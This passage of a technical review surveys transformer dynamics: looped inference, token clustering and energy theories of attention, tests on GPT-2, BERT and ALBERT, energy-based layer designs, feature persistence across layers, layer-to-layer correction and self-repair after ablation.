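*Inner Loop Inference* reports smaller gains. Its gentlest looping method averages the looped states with the normal one. This raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on GSM8K from 25.0% to 26.0%, each with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Results for Llama 3 8B were mixed. Random noise of the same size as the looped change usually gave slightly lower scores than looping. This suggests that the direction of the change matters, but most of the differences are too small to be sure. Averaging keeps the state close to its normal path, which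 limits both the benefit and the harm.

Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, tested a loop of this kind in Qwen3-8B, using 25% more computation per token. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on a harder mathematics test, but neither gain was statistically significant. They also trained models with a loop and compared each with an identically trained model without one. At 0.8 billion parameters, the loop raised average accuracy on the two tests from 44.2% to 48.3%. Part of this gain came from answers that would otherwise have hit the length limit, but the looped model stayed ahead when a simple rule forced both models to finish. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, the loop made no significant difference.

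Models that learn to loop during large-scale pretraining do benefit from it, though the benefit of each further loop can fall quickly. Gao and colleagues built Loopie, in which each layer runs twice before the next one starts. They compared extra loops with the same multiple of separate layers, and looping compared best at two loops and less well after that. One would expect diminishing returns if the state were settling, but Gao and colleagues measured benchmark scores, which could level off while the state kept changing.

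Retrofitted Llama gives the clearest comparison between the two kinds of model because it contains layers from an ordinary one. Its state settles, but only after a conversion. Sukthanker and Cameron say this conversion took about 50 billion tokens of training for models of this size. They trained their own loops on at most 5.2 billion tokens, so the null results at 4 and 9 billion parameters may partly reflect too little training.

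## Convergence between tokens: clustering and energy

The state at each position can settle while the positions remain very different from one another. Separate mathematical work examines whether the vectors at different positions move closer together as they pass through the layers. Under strong simplifications, attention provably pulls them all to a single point. This is about as close as anyone has come to proving that a transformer moves its whole state toward agreement, but its significance depends on the kind of agreement and how much of the result holds in trained models.

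### Tokens as particles on a sphere

*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer as a system of interacting particles, where each token's velocity depends on the positions of all the others. Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet develop this model in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023). They keep attention, residual addition and normalization, but drop the MLPs. Normalization gives every token vector length 1, so the tokens lie on a sphere. The model treats depth as continuous time.

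In a real attention head, learned query and key matrices determine which tokens match, and a value matrix determines what passes between them. The simplest version of the theory replaces all three with the identity matrix. Each token then attends most to tokens that point in a similar direction, and copies them unchanged. With x(i) for the vector at position i and ⟨x(i), x(j)⟩ for the inner product, the weights are

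w(i,j) = exp(β⟨x(i), x(j)⟩) / Z(i)

where Z(i) is the sum that makes the weights at position i add up to 1, and β sets how sharply attention concentrates on the best match. The token at i moves along the surface of the sphere toward the weighted average of all the tokens.

The interaction energy of the whole state is

E = (1/2β) · Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β⟨x(i), x(j)⟩)

It is large when many tokens point in similar directions. If only token i moves, E rises fastest in the direction Σⱼ exp(β⟨x(i), x(j)⟩) · x(j), which is the attention average multiplied by Z(i). Attention therefore moves every token in the direction that raises E fastest, and adding up the tokens' effects gives

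dE/dt = Σᵢ Z(i) · ‖dx(i)/dt‖²

No term on the right can be negative, so the energy rises until every token has stopped. Its highest value belongs to the state in which all the vectors are identical. (Some authors put a minus sign in front of E, so that it falls.)

Two tokens are enough to show this. Let x(1) = (1, 0), x(2) = (0, 1) and β = 1. Token 1 has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0 with token 2, so its attention weights are e/(e + 1) = 0.73 and 1/(e + 1) = 0.27, and its attention average is (0.73, 0.27). Adding this to x(1) gives (1.73, 0.27), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.99, 0.15). By symmetry, token 2 moves to (0.15, 0.99).

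| Steps taken | Weight on the other token | Angle between the tokens | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 90° | 3.72 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 72° | 4.07 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 52° | 4.57 |

As the tokens get closer, the attention weights between them increase. The energy approaches its maximum of 5.44 as the angle between the tokens approaches zero.

### Fast clustering, slow merging

*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* proves that, with identity weights, tokens cluster at any β when the sphere has at least three dimensions. When there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, the tokens converge exponentially fast. They end in rank collapse, in which every position holds the same vector.

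Before that, the tokens usually gather into several separate clusters, which merge very slowly. These clusters are called metastable because they last a long time but are not permanent. They last because of the exponential in the attention weights. If β is 10 instead of 1 in the example above, each token gives the other a weight of only 0.00005 and turns by about a thousandth of a degree. A token with a close neighbour would still join it quickly.

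Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, estimate how long small clusters survive in a similar model with discrete layers and as many dimensions as tokens. Let N be the number of tokens, γ the share of each new vector that comes from attention, and Δ the gap between clusters, which is 1 minus the highest cosine between any two of them. Up to a constant factor, the number of layers before the clusters merge is

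exp(β√N · Δ) / (γN)

For β = 1, γ = 0.3 and clusters at right angles, this gives about 700 layers for 100 tokens and about 4 million for 400 tokens. But a large cluster can form in time that grows only logarithmically with N. The theory therefore predicts clusters far more often than complete collapse at ordinary depths. When β is small, however, attention averages so broadly that the tokens go straight to rank collapse.

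Even with fixed weights, convergence to a single point is a special case. Geshkovski and colleagues had already shown in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) that the shape tokens gather around depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix, and that the initial tokens determine where the clusters form.

### Attention as retrieval from a memory

The energy view of attention is related to the Hopfield network, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982. The network stores a set of patterns and completes a damaged one by repeatedly lowering an energy. Modern versions replace the damaged pattern with a softmax-weighted average of the stored patterns, which is nearly what an attention head does.

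Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cue is (0.8, 0.6). With β = 10, the first update gives (0.88, 0.12), and the second comes within 0.001 of the first pattern, so the network has retrieved it. With β = 1, the first update gives (0.55, 0.45), a blend of the two, so this kind of memory can settle on an average of stored patterns instead of retrieving one.

In a Hopfield network, the stored patterns stay fixed while the cue changes. In self-attention, every token is both a cue and a stored pattern, so the stored patterns also change during retrieval, and repeated retrieval can make the tokens cluster.

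Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, state when an attention layer is exactly one step of gradient descent on such an energy. For a token z that reads from tokens h(i), the energy is

F = −T · log Σᵢ exp(−‖z − W·h(i)‖² / 2T)

where T is a temperature. F is low when z lies close to at least one of the transformed tokens W·h(i). For attention to descend it, the product of the query and key matrices must equal W, and the value matrix must be a positive multiple of W. All the vectors z and W·h(i) must also have the same length. Otherwise the squared distance depends on their lengths as well as on the inner product that attention computes.

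If trained transformers had such a function for the whole state, each layer would improve the same number, the state could not cycle, and the function's value would show which of two states fits together better. The function has to be fixed in advance for this to mean anything. Otherwise even the number of layers remaining would qualify, since it falls at every layer, but it carries no information about the state. "Fits together" would mean only what the chosen energy measures, which in the clustering theory is similarity.

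### What trained models change

Trained models break nearly every assumption behind the proof that the energy rises, most basically the one about the weights. If the value matrix were −1 times the identity, the first step in the two-token example would turn the tokens from perpendicular to exactly opposite, and the energy would fall from 3.72 to 3.09. The proof extends to some other symmetric weights, but training doesn't force the value matrix to match the query and key matrices. Ren and colleagues suggest that this freedom may let a model find a better optimization path, but it also removes the guarantee that the layer moves downhill.

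The sphere is a simplification too, since GPT-style models don't normalize the stream itself. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies attention without normalization. Its theorem implies that with identity weights, the distance between two tokens never shrinks. In the example, the first step without rescaling takes the tokens to (1.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 1.73), so the distance between them grows from 1.41 to 2.07 while the angle shrinks from 90° to 72°. Someone who measured only the cosine would conclude that the tokens were losing their differences. With some other weights, all the tokens shrink toward zero, and the paper found that this harms performance in trained models.

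An MLP can push similar tokens apart. The weights also differ between layers, so even if every layer lowered its own energy function, a step that did so could raise the next layer's.

The causal mask can make the energy fall even with identity weights. In one example with β = 1, token 1 is at 0° on a circle, token 2 is at 90°, and ten later tokens are at 110°. Token 2 can attend only to itself and token 1, so it moves toward token 1 and away from the later tokens. They follow more slowly because they mostly attend to one another, so the total energy falls at first. In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) explain that the masked dynamics aren't a gradient flow and that existing methods based on a quantity that only rises or only falls don't work for them. They prove that, for certain symmetric value matrices with a positive largest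 eigenvalue and under some further conditions, the tokens gather at two opposite points instead of one.

### Tests on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT

In 2026, one author on the forum LessWrong tested these predictions on trained language models. *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* and *Transformers Resist Their Own Architecture* cover the GPT-2 family, BERT and ALBERT. Tokens in BERT and ALBERT can attend in both directions, and ALBERT applies one block repeatedly. The nine prompts included a Wikipedia article, a letter, computer code and a control made of repeated full stops. For comparison, the author also tested untrained versions of GPT-2 Large and ALBERT-base, with random weights of the same overall size as the trained ones.

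The simplest measure is the share of token pairs whose vectors have a cosine above 0.9. It would be 1 after complete collapse.

| Model | Weights | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Trained | Reaches 0.87–0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | Trained | About 0.01–0.16 |
| GPT-2 Large | Random | Levels off near 0.75 |
| ALBERT-base, 12 passes as in training | Trained | About 0 |
| ALBERT-base, many more passes | Trained | About 1 |
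| ALBERT-xlarge, 48 passes | Trained | Below 0.30 |
| ALBERT-base | Random | 1 by about the third pass |

Clustering is strongest in the untrained controls. Trained ALBERT-base collapses only when it runs well past its normal depth, where training did not reward keeping tokens apart. The author concludes that the architecture drives tokens together and that training counteracts this. The ALBERT comparison supports this well, although the controls use one particular choice of random weights, and a network's weights at the start of training may differ in size.

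In every trained model, the interaction energy fell at some layer for every prompt and every β tested. In the random models it generally rose. The causal mask can't fully explain the drops, because the energy also fell in trained ALBERT and BERT, which have no such mask. In trained GPT-2 Large, tokens moved apart through most of the layers and came closer only near the end. Ordinary trained transformers therefore don't consistently increase this energy, though they might still steadily increase or decrease some other function.

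The evidence for metastable clusters is weaker. In *Transformers Resist Their Own Architecture*, a standard clustering program assigned about half of the tokens in trained GPT-2 models to clusters, with roughly 50 clusters per prompt. But the program counted even a single pair of nearby tokens as a cluster, and the random model had a similar share of tokens in clusters. *Part 1* reports plateaus, runs of layers over which the clustering barely changes, but it identifies them mainly from the share of pairs above 0.9. It acknowledges that a collapsed state also counts as a plateau by that rule. *Part 1* also found that neighbouring layers arrange the tokens in nearly the same way, as one would expect of any stack that makes small updates. In ALBERT-base, over 48 passes on the Wikipedia text, the average cluster lasted only about five layers.

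Attention in the trained model also doesn't work as the theory requires, with metastable clusters surviving because their members attend mostly to one another. From about layer 7 onward in trained GPT-2 Large, unclustered tokens received almost 90% of the attention, although they made up only about half of the tokens. The author notes that a single fixed token, such as the one that marks the start of a text, might attract much of this attention.

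The posts also measure whether attention divides into groups of tokens that mainly attend to one another, and find stronger division in trained models. For GPT-2, the causal mask can produce this result by itself. The method rescales each attention matrix until every row and every column sums to 1. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so the single entry in its row must be 1. That entry also brings its column to 1, so no later token can place any weight on it. The same argument applies to each later token in turn, so the only matrix that meets the requirement has every token attending only to itself, which looks like perfect division into groups. Stopping the rescaling early gives less extreme values, but the mask still affects them. The same comparison in ALBERT avoids this problem and also shows stronger division after training.

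### Random weights and trained escapes

Two theories from 2026 relax the assumption of fixed, identical weights. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) draw a new random value matrix for every layer, much as engineers do before training. In the limit where the number of layers goes to infinity and each layer's contribution shrinks, two tokens either merge or end up pointing in opposite directions. Which outcomes are possible depends on β and the number of dimensions. Simulations with more than two tokens also produced opposite groups.

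Random weights thus don't have to produce a single cluster. This may help explain why random ALBERT, which repeats the same weights in every layer, collapsed completely, while random GPT-2 Large, which has new weights in each layer, did not. The theory matches these models only loosely, because it leaves out MLPs and keeps the query and key matrices fixed. Tokens that settle into two opposite directions can still lose information, since a state with only two possible directions can distinguish very few tokens.

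Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, ask what training adds. Their model has fixed attention that attracts similar tokens, a little noise, and an MLP in each layer that training can adjust. The training objective is the loss at the last layer plus a penalty on the size of the MLP weights. They find three phases:

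1. In the early layers, attention pulls the tokens into a cluster while the MLPs do almost nothing.
2. Through the middle layers, the tokens stay near the cluster, because holding them anywhere else would require large weights in many layers.
3. In the last layers, the MLPs move the tokens out of the cluster toward a state with a lower loss.

The penalty explains the timing. If the MLPs pushed the tokens apart early, attention would pull them back together, and the MLPs would have to separate them again, incurring the penalty a second time. Isobe and colleagues show that a single training step is enough to start the escape at the end.

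In this model, attention brings the tokens to a plateau, where they linger near one configuration, and the useful answer appears when they leave it. The plateau is therefore not a settled state that only needs decoding. The GPT-2 Large measurements don't clearly match the model's prediction. The tokens spread out through the middle layers and moved together near the end, which is closer to the reverse. This disagreement isn't surprising, because Isobe and colleagues train only the MLPs and use a loss that depends on the overall distribution of tokens but not their order. The theory is better evidence that training can overcome clustering than of where in a language model this happens.

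### Building the energy in

A designer can start from an energy and derive the layer from it, rather than look for an energy in a trained transformer. *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) does this for a GPT-style model that applies a single block repeatedly. The earlier Energy Transformer used one energy for the whole sequence, but a causal mask breaks its guarantee that this energy steadily falls. NRGPT instead gives each token its own energy, which depends on that token and the ones before it.

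The first token depends on no other token, so its energy can only fall, and it eventually settles. Until then, it may raise the second token's energy. Once the first token has settled, the second token's energy can only fall, and the same holds for each later token once all the tokens before it have settled. Dehmamy and colleagues prove this for a restricted choice of step sizes. In a test on nested arithmetic with 30 steps, every token ended with lower energy than it started with, though the energy of some tokens rose along the way.

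NRGPT performs worse than an ordinary GPT mostly because it reuses one block. On a large collection of web text, its validation loss was 3.47, compared with 3.45 for a repeated GPT block without an energy and 2.92 for an ordinary GPT, so adding an energy to the repeated block made little difference. The ordinary model had 124 million parameters and the other two had 85–90 million. Dehmamy and colleagues say that the versions guaranteed to descend the energy don't necessarily perform best.

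*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the usual design. In its framework, each layer takes one or more steps on its own energy while the vectors it reads from stay fixed. A standard attention head is exactly one such step if it uses one matrix for both keys and values and another for both queries and output. A gated MLP, the kind Llama uses, is also such a step if the same matrix maps into and out of its hidden layer.

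Models with these shared weights used about half the usual attention parameters and two-thirds of the MLP parameters, and came close to matching Llama-style models at around a hundred million parameters. Taking two steps within a layer improved them further, but a third step brought no consistent benefit. Running an ordinary MLP layer twice in the same experiment brought little or no gain, so the second step helped when the layer had an energy to descend.

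This is good evidence that a transformer can work well when each layer optimizes something. It doesn't provide a single measure for the whole stack, because the next layer has a different energy and starts from different fixed vectors. NRGPT comes closer to a shared measure, but only by using the same weights at every step. Reinterpreting an ordinary model provides the least evidence of the three, because it identifies an energy that attention would descend if the weights satisfied certain conditions, and trained weights generally don't.

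### Similar is not the same as compatible

Even a proof that trained transformers raise the interaction energy at every layer would not show that they make their representations consistent. The energy is highest when the vectors are alike in every respect, whereas consistent representations only need to be compatible. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the vectors at "keys" and "are" should both encode that the subject is plural, but they need to differ in most other respects because they represent different words and are used to predict different next words.

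Complete convergence destroys information permanently. If every position holds the same vector, any weighted average of those vectors is that same vector, whatever the attention weights are. Each later layer applies the same functions to identical inputs, so the positions stay identical and the model makes the same prediction everywhere. The positions are consistent only because the information that distinguished them is gone. Identical predictions would also break the rule in the earlier example, where two cells must hold different digits.

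Vectors with high cosine similarity can also encode contradictory information. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If a positive second number means that a door is open and a negative one means that it is closed, the two vectors encode opposite states of the door. A large component shared by all tokens can keep the cosine high while later layers can still read such differences. This may be how GPT-2 Small can function with about 90% of its token pairs above the 0.9 threshold.

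For the same reason, the falling energy in GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT isn't evidence that their representations become less consistent. Tokens that move apart may be acquiring different but compatible information. Clustering would be relevant if an experimenter first found the part of the vectors that encodes a particular fact, such as whether the door is open, and then showed that attention makes that part more similar across positions while leaving the rest of each vector distinct.

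## Persistence and correction: does later processing keep what earlier layers wrote?

A fact encoded at one position is useful only if it survives until a later layer uses it. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so what it writes stays there until another layer cancels it. But addition alone doesn't protect the content from being canceled. Persistence would be stronger if later layers wrote the content again or restored it after damage.

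Suppose one direction in the stream holds 4 units of some content, such as the sentence's subject being plural. The table shows what four kinds of next layer would write, and the resulting total, in a normal run and in a run where an experimenter has deleted the 4 units.

| Next layer | Writes normally | Total normally | Writes after deletion | Total after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the content | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
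| Rewrites it from another source | +2 | 6 | +2 | 2 |
| Restores it | 0 | 4 | +2 | 2 |
| Erases it | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals alone can be misleading. After the deletion, the rewriting layer and the restoring layer both leave 2 units, although only the restoring layer changed its output in response to the deletion. The erasing layer leaves the same total with or without the deletion, which could be mistaken for perfect repair.

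### Following features from layer to layer

To measure persistence, researchers need units of content that they can follow. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express a state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

- z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)
- ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Training pushes ĥ toward h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction in the stream. Many features have a recognizable meaning. Each layer usually has its own autoencoder, so researchers must match features between neighbouring layers.

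Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared when features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small were active over 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed through if its activity had a correlation of at least 0.95 with that of some feature in the next layer. One feature for panic and anxiety passed this test from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers.

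A feature could seem to disappear because the next autoencoder fails to represent it. In that case, its direction should show up in the part of the next state that the autoencoder can't reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues found no sign of this and suggest that the features may have split or merged.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used the same autoencoders for GPT-2 small but compared the features' directions. In layer 0, 86.8% of the features had no close match in layer 1. Between layers 1 and 2, only 16% had no close match, and later steps preserved 60–70% of features. In Gemma-2-2B, 82.8% of features had no match after the first step, but fewer than 5% lacked one in later layers.

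Whether most features in the later layers of GPT-2 small vanish or persist at each step depends on the measure. A correlation of 0.95 is a strict requirement, while Cho and colleagues accepted a match at a cosine of 0.3, where only 9% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The measures can also disagree because a later layer could write the same information in a new direction, which would preserve the correlation but not the cosine. If later layers simply leave a feature in place, both should be preserved, since adding other vectors doesn't change the original one.

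Neither measure identifies why a feature persists across layers. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) investigated this in Gemma 2 2B in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. For each active feature in a layer's output, they looked for the most similar direction in the residual stream entering the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. A match only in the incoming stream suggests that the feature passed through the layer, and a match only in a sublayer's output suggests that the layer created it. Matches in both suggest that the layer processed an existing feature. After about layer 18 of 26, fewer features came from the MLP alone, and more came from the incoming stream.

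They then deleted the matching feature and checked whether the later one still became active. The later feature weakened more when the deleted one was its only active source. Features with several sources therefore get some support from layers that write them again, as in the second row of the table. But this support was already present in the normal run, so it isn't evidence that the model responds to damage.

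A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for several layers at once, with a separate output direction for each layer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this lets researchers distinguish features that persist unchanged from features that later layers modify. But a crosscoder feature may have a direction at every layer and still depend mainly on one of them. *fmxcoders* (2026) therefore proposes two measures of whether a feature spans several layers, one based on the lengths of its output directions and one on how it functions. A feature that spans several layers might still have been written once and carried to later layers by addition.

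### Layers that partly reverse the one before

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed the cosine between every pair of layer contributions at about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and averaged the results. In many models, each layer's contribution pointed partly against that of the layer directly before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively related. If layers mostly added new content or strengthened old content, the contributions of adjacent layers would also be perpendicular or point in similar directions.

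The researchers call this the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism. It appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) but not in GPT-2 or Phi, and it was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Typical values ranged from −0.3 to −0.15, and the lowest were around −0.4. Patrawala and colleagues suggest dropout may explain the exceptions, since GPT-2 and Phi both include it after each sublayer. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could make it risky for a layer to cancel an output that might be missing.

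A cosine of −0.2 is a modest reversal. If the two contributions have the same length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Only 4% of the second contribution's squared length lies along the first's direction, and the rest is perpendicular to it.

A cosine of −0.1 is still far from chance. For random vectors with 4,096 entries, the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. But real contributions are concentrated in fewer directions. In the layers of Llama 3.1 8B where the effect is strongest, 500–800 directions account for 80% of the variation. Patrawala and colleagues therefore also paired each layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. The cosines of these pairs averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the average. They used −0.1 as the threshold for counting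 a correction, partly because the observed cosines formed two groups, one around −0.2 and one around +0.1, with a gap near −0.1.

The reversal develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent reversal 5% of the way through pretraining. By 21%, it had begun to appear in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread. Two OLMo 2 models developed similarly. This is hard to reconcile with nostalgebraist's argument that weight decay favours small, economical steps, because writing something and then cancelling it uses weights twice. The reversal either serves a purpose or is hard for training to avoid.

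Both attention and MLP sublayers contribute to reversing earlier outputs, but the MLPs do most of it. MLP outputs opposed those of the preceding MLP and the preceding attention sublayer, while attention outputs opposed only those of earlier MLPs. Attention sublayers tended to reinforce one another.

### Does a layer respond to its neighbour?

Two layers' contributions could oppose each other because both depend on something earlier in the stack. To test for a direct effect, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer read the stream. The next layer's output opposed the contribution more strongly when they enlarged it and less strongly when they shrank it. The relationship was nearly linear, but the correction began to level off at much larger factors.

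When Patrawala and colleagues removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often wrote in its direction, especially in early layers. A layer that only erased content would have written nothing in that direction. So the next layer seems to move this part of the stream toward some intermediate amount, removing an excess and partly making up a shortage. They caution that such large changes put the model in states it doesn't normally reach, and that the compensation may come from a separate mechanism.

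The experiment shows that the next layer responds to the contribution, but not that the response is specific to it. The layer might oppose almost any vector added to its input, and the next measurement gives some reason to suspect that it does.

Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian J of the layer's contribution. If a small change Δ enters the layer, the contribution changes by about JΔ, so Δ + JΔ remains afterwards. To find out which changes the layer opposes, they replaced J with the average of J and its transpose:

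J̄ = ½(J + Jᵀ)

The sign of Δ · JΔ shows whether the response points with Δ or against it, and replacing J with J̄ doesn't change the value of Δ · JΔ. J̄ also has perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. The layer removes the whole change along an eigenvector if its eigenvalue is −1, leaves the change alone if it is 0, and adds half as much again if it is 0.5.

They then broke one layer's contribution down into the next layer's eigenvectors and examined the 50 with the largest shares of it. In 50 cases with correction, the eigenvalues clustered around −1, with a smaller group around 0.5. In 50 cases without correction, they clustered around 0. When correction occurs, the next layer therefore opposes some parts of its predecessor's contribution and reinforces others, rather than shrinking all of it evenly. However, the 50 directions account for only a little over 15% of the contribution's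 squared length, so the pattern may not hold for the rest.

About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Such a layer would partly oppose a small change in most directions, whichever earlier layer the change came from. This fits a general pull toward some usual state at least as well as it fits a layer correcting the output of the one before it.

### Rejected proposals or something simpler

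Patrawala and colleagues interpret their findings as "propose-and-reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses the context to remove the wrong ones. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer might remove all but the millions feature. They say they don't test this interpretation.

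The main evidence for propose-and-reject comes from differences between tokens. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, line breaks averaged 12.4 corrections across the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, while "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates, punctuation and brackets generally had many corrections, and self-contained content words had few. This is roughly what propose-and-reject predicts, because the meaning of a digit or a bracket depends heavily on the surrounding text. The number of corrections also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

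These patterns are suggestive, but the researchers arrived at the explanation based on context after seeing the lists, and frequent tokens such as "I", "you" and "not" also had many corrections. The token that marks the start of a text had no corrections in Llama and one in Gemma, which fits the explanation because that token has no context to use. But Liu and colleagues found that the middle layers barely change the first tokens of documents, so there may be little to correct there for reasons other than the lack of context.

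A simpler explanation is that the next layer removes by-products. A model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and writing one feature also writes a little of others. The next layer could remove these extra bits in the same way every time, without evaluating candidates. This would also produce selective correction that grows with the previous layer's output. One could distinguish the two explanations by giving a layer the same contribution in two different contexts. Under propose-and-reject, the layer would remove different parts of the contribution in each context, while a fixed clean-up would remove the same parts in both.

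The removed content might also have been an intermediate result that only the next layer used. That would help explain why the reversal comes so soon, which Patrawala and colleagues find puzzling because content erased one layer later is available to only one layer. If this explanation is right, deleting the content before the next layer can use it should harm the prediction, whereas deleting a wrong candidate or a by-product should not.

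They also considered normalization as a cause. It hides the residual stream's norm from each sublayer, so a sublayer might write extra as a safety margin, which the next layer then trims. But the correction is selective, and it persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalize the sublayers' outputs. Both findings count against this as the whole explanation.

Finally, the next layer may move content instead of removing it. Suppose a layer turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). Its contribution is (−1, 1), which has a cosine of −0.71 with (1, 0), but the information is still there in the second coordinate. The eigenvalues don't reveal this. If a layer rotates every state in a plane by 90 degrees, then

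J = [−1 −1; 1 −1] and J̄ = [−1 0; 0 −1]

where a semicolon starts a new row. Both eigenvalues of J̄ are −1, which Patrawala and colleagues interpret as complete reversal. Yet rotating the plane back would recover the original state exactly.

Other measurements on Llama 3.1 8B make this a serious possibility. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts compared the directions each layer responds to most strongly with the directions in which it writes the response. The overlap would be 1 if they were the same and about 0.016 if they were unrelated. Excluding the part of the stream that addition carries forward, the measured overlap stayed below about 0.2 at every layer. Layers therefore mostly write in different directions from the ones they read. Fernando and Guitchounts also emphasize that about 98% of the eigenvalues of J come in complex pairs, which indicates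 rotation, but this is weaker evidence because a random matrix of this size would have about 99%.

The measurements of the reversal are therefore reliable, but its purpose is unknown. The reversal also can't explain why features are replaced so quickly in GPT-2 small, because GPT-2 models don't show it.

### Compatibility with the results from Pythia

A cosine of −0.2 is an angle of about 102 degrees, which is still close to perpendicular, so systematic reversal is compatible with the weak correlations that Liu and colleagues found between neighbouring contributions in Pythia. Patrawala and colleagues didn't test Pythia, so it may lack the effect, as GPT-2 does.

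Ensemble averaging can't fully explain what neighbouring layers do, at least in the five families that show reversal. If two layers made independent estimates of the same change, the average inner product of their contributions would be zero or positive, because both would contain that change. A consistently negative cosine means that the layers are not independent in this sense. This agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that skipping an early layer of Llama 3.1 70B strongly changes what later layers write.

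### Self-repair after a deletion

Removing part of a model often changes its output less than experimenters expect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed the output of one attention layer while a model was recalling facts, another attention layer compensated. They also found late MLPs that lower the score of the most likely token. Self-repair occurred even in models trained without dropout, which had no parts removed during training.

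To measure self-repair, researchers compare a component's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit, with how much that logit falls when they remove the component. If the direct effect is 3 but the logit falls by only 2, later components have made up for 1, or a third of the loss.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text. Later components usually restored only part of the head's direct effect, though the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes the model overcorrected. Some of this recovery came from the final normalization. Removing a head's output can shorten the residual stream vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. This could make up for as much as 30% of the direct effect.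 Recovery also came from a small number of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and do so less when the head is gone.

The best-understood case is a single attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Copy Suppression*. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they may predict "love" again.
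2. The head compares this prediction with the earlier tokens and attends to the one that matches.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the score of that token.

This mechanism, copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. It also produces self-repair. Suppose an earlier head adds 3 to the score of "love" and the suppressing head subtracts 1, for a total of 2. Removing the earlier head leaves no prediction to suppress, so the total falls to 0, a drop of 2 even though the removed head had contributed 3. On a test in which GPT-2 small had to supply the correct one of two names, copy suppression explained 39% of the self-repair.

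No component in this example restored what the experimenter removed. The suppressing head worked as it always does, but there was less for it to suppress. The change in normalization and the neurons that write less against the output also work indirectly. Of these mechanisms, only the compensating attention layer in *The Hydra Effect* comes close to the third row of the table. Copy suppression is also a case of one component correcting earlier ones, in a model family where neighbouring layers show no systematic reversal.

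Experiments that delete individual features are also hard to interpret, because high recovery may mean that the deletion did little damage. Cho and colleagues deleted features that respond to a single word, which lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder. With one family of autoencoders, however, the word returned to within twice its original rank in 96–98% of cases. On the same base model, deleting a feature from one autoencoder could destroy the prediction, while the model compensated almost at once for a deletion based on another. The model's ability to repair itself can't depend on the choice of autoencoder. Some features probably capture only part of the information about a word, so deleting them leaves the rest in place.

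### Moving a state off course

An experimenter can also push a state off its normal path and see whether later layers bring it back. If they do, the path is like an attractor, a state or path that nearby states return to.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B. They found the two directions in which its states vary most across texts and layers, and laid a grid of about 100 points over that plane. They then replaced the state of one short prompt at a chosen layer with the state corresponding to a grid point. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the states tended to return toward their normal path. After replacements at layer 0, they varied widely and often ended far away. The results were even worse at layer 31, but no later layers remained to bring the state back.

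Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the model may correct its own errors. Their results come from one prompt, and they tracked only two of 4,096 dimensions, so large differences could have remained in the others.

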